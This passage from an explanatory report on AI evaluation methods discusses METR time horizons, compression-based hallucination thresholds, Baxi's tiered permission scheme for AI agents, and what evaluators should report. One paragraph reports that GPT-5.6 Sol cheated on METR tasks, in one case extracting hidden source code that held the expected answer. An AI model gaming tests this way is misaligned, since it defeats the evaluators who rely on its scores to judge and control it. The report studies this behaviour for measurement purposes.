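A threshold of this kind can show how far apart two models are, which a single pass-fail test cannot. On the newer task suite in METR (2026), one version of GPT-4 had a 50 per cent horizon of 3.6 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes, about 90 times as long. Tasks of one fixed length would show only that one model fails and the other passes. Compression thresholds offer less of this benefit because their scale ends at c = 1, which four of Baxi's nine models had already reached.

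The success rate that METR chooses has a large effect. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter horizon at 50 per cent, 2 hours 53 minutes, but a slightly longer one at 80 per cent, 32 minutes. On METR's fitted curves, the two horizons are related by

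H₈₀ = H₅₀ × (1/4)^(1/β),

where β is the steepness of the curve. The published values imply a β of about 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.82 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Reporting two thresholds therefore recovers some information about the curve's shape that one threshold loses.

Even a well-measured horizon does not separate the tasks a model can do from those it cannot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

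Changing the tasks also changed the horizons. When METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, the 50 per cent horizon rose by 11 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 55 per cent for GPT-5, but fell by 57 per cent for that version of GPT-4. A later analysis by METR (2026) found that leaving out publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. An onset measured on eight textbook concepts could be at least as sensitive to the choice of concepts.

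How unusual behaviour is scored can matter more than any of this. When METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
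|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. In a compression test, abstentions and replies in the wrong format raise the same problem. An evaluator should decide how to score them before seeing the results, and publish the onset of hallucination under each reasonable scoring method.

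Equal distances along the scale may not represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps in c have the same weakness because they remove unequal amounts of information, so moving the onset from 0.25 to 0.5 may not be as large an improvement as moving it from 0.5 to 0.75.

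These problems may affect comparisons over time less than they affect individual values. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reports that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. No comparable series of compression thresholds exists, so nobody knows whether their trend would be equally stable.

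METR's thresholds also take many runs and a lot of time to measure. It runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs per model, and the process usually takes at least one to two weeks. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors wrote that the team needed a measure people could interpret, but that this one is "not very data-efficient". Thresholds are also harder to measure for better models. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

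### Turning scores into permissions

Someone eventually has to turn even a detailed measurement into a yes-or-no decision. Baxi proposes the Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy, a system for controlling what AI agents may do with money, and argues that its permissions must be discrete because an agent either can or cannot carry out a contract: "a 73%-authorized agent is operationally meaningless". Discrete levels also make clear who is responsible when an agent exceeds its authority.

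Each agent receives three scores, for following constraints, resisting false information and what Baxi calls behavioural alignment. A step function converts each score into a tier, and the lowest of the three tiers determines the agent's permissions and budget. Suppose tiers 1, 2 and 3 require scores of at least 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. An agent with scores of 0.95, 0.72 and 0.91 reaches tiers 3, 2 and 3, so it gets the permissions and budget of tier 2 despite its higher scores on the other two measures.

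The argument works better for some permissions than for others. An agent either may or may not create sub-agents, but its spending limit could rise smoothly with its score. An agent that scored 73 per cent, for example, could be allowed to spend $7,300 instead of $10,000. The argument is also about decisions rather than tests. Baxi's system keeps scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and applies the cut-offs afterwards, so it would not need a pass-fail test.

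The scores, which do not include HOC, are not yet good enough to control money. The score for resisting false information comes from the DDFT, where the direction of FAR is still unresolved, and the score for following constraints comes from the Compression-Decay Comprehension Test, whose published averages conflict. Baxi takes the lowest compliance at any of five compression levels, which would catch a dip at the middle levels but also makes a low score by chance more likely. If a model's true compliance is 0.75 at every level and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the lowest of the five will fall below 0.70 in about 58 per cent of audits.

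The behavioural alignment score has a different flaw. It comes from the Action-Gating Test, a five-turn conversation that puts a model under pressure with conflicting considerations and fabricated institutional demands. As Baxi describes the rule, a model scores zero unless it changes its position or its confidence falls by at least two points, even if it was right to hold its position. An agent with a budget should resist fabricated demands, and the DDFT is meant to reward that resistance, so the two tests may reward opposite behaviour.

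Baxi acknowledges that nobody has calibrated the cut-offs or tested the system in practice. One of his three mathematical results also fails. He defines overall safety as the average robustness of the agents, weighted by the money each has at risk, and claims that it cannot fall as more agents join. But if an agent with a robustness of 0.6 joins one with 0.9 and the same amount at risk, the average drops from 0.9 to 0.75. The proof shows only that the new agent's contribution is not negative, which does not prevent the average from falling.

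A discrete gate can still be sensible with better inputs. The operator could limit the effect of chance by requiring the lower end of a score's confidence interval, instead of the score itself, to clear the cut-off. Baxi admits that the full audits would be expensive and suggests cheap screening tests that trigger them only when needed.

### Choosing a test and reporting the result

A pass-fail test is the better choice when the conditions of use are known and fixed. If a medical assistant always receives the complete leaflet, every test question should include the complete leaflet. Pass-fail tests also suit frequent checks after software updates, where repeating five levels each time would take too many runs. The two-ended test is enough to find out whether a model needs the text, and the area suits comparisons between models when no particular standard applies.

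An onset threshold is most useful to someone who has to set a minimum amount of text. It should come from the compressor that the finished system will use, on similar documents. To let others interpret it, the evaluator should publish:

- the compressor and its settings, the measured length at each level, and how often the decisive facts survived;
- the cut-off, the reason for choosing it, and whether the onset means the last pass or the first failure;
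- the score at every level, with its confidence interval and the number of questions;
- the shares of false claims, abstentions and unusable replies, and the rules for scoring them;
- the identity of any model judges and the results of a human check on them; and
- the version of the model under test, the instructions it received, and any texts for which no onset appeared.

For Model Q, the central part of such a report might read as follows, with invented figures for 400 questions:

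Accuracy was 0.92 with the full text and 0.45 with none. It was 0.80 (0.76 to 0.84) at c = 0.5 and 0.62 (0.57 to 0.67) at c = 0.75, so it first fell below 0.70 between these two levels. From the lower level to the higher, the share of replies with false claims rose from 8 to 13 per cent, and the share of abstentions rose from 12 to 25 per cent. The decisive fact survived compression for 74 per cent of the questions at c = 0.5 and 36 per cent at c = 0.75.

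These survival rates are enough to explain both scores under the earlier formula for A(c). The same model would therefore have had a later onset if the compressor had kept more of the decisive facts.
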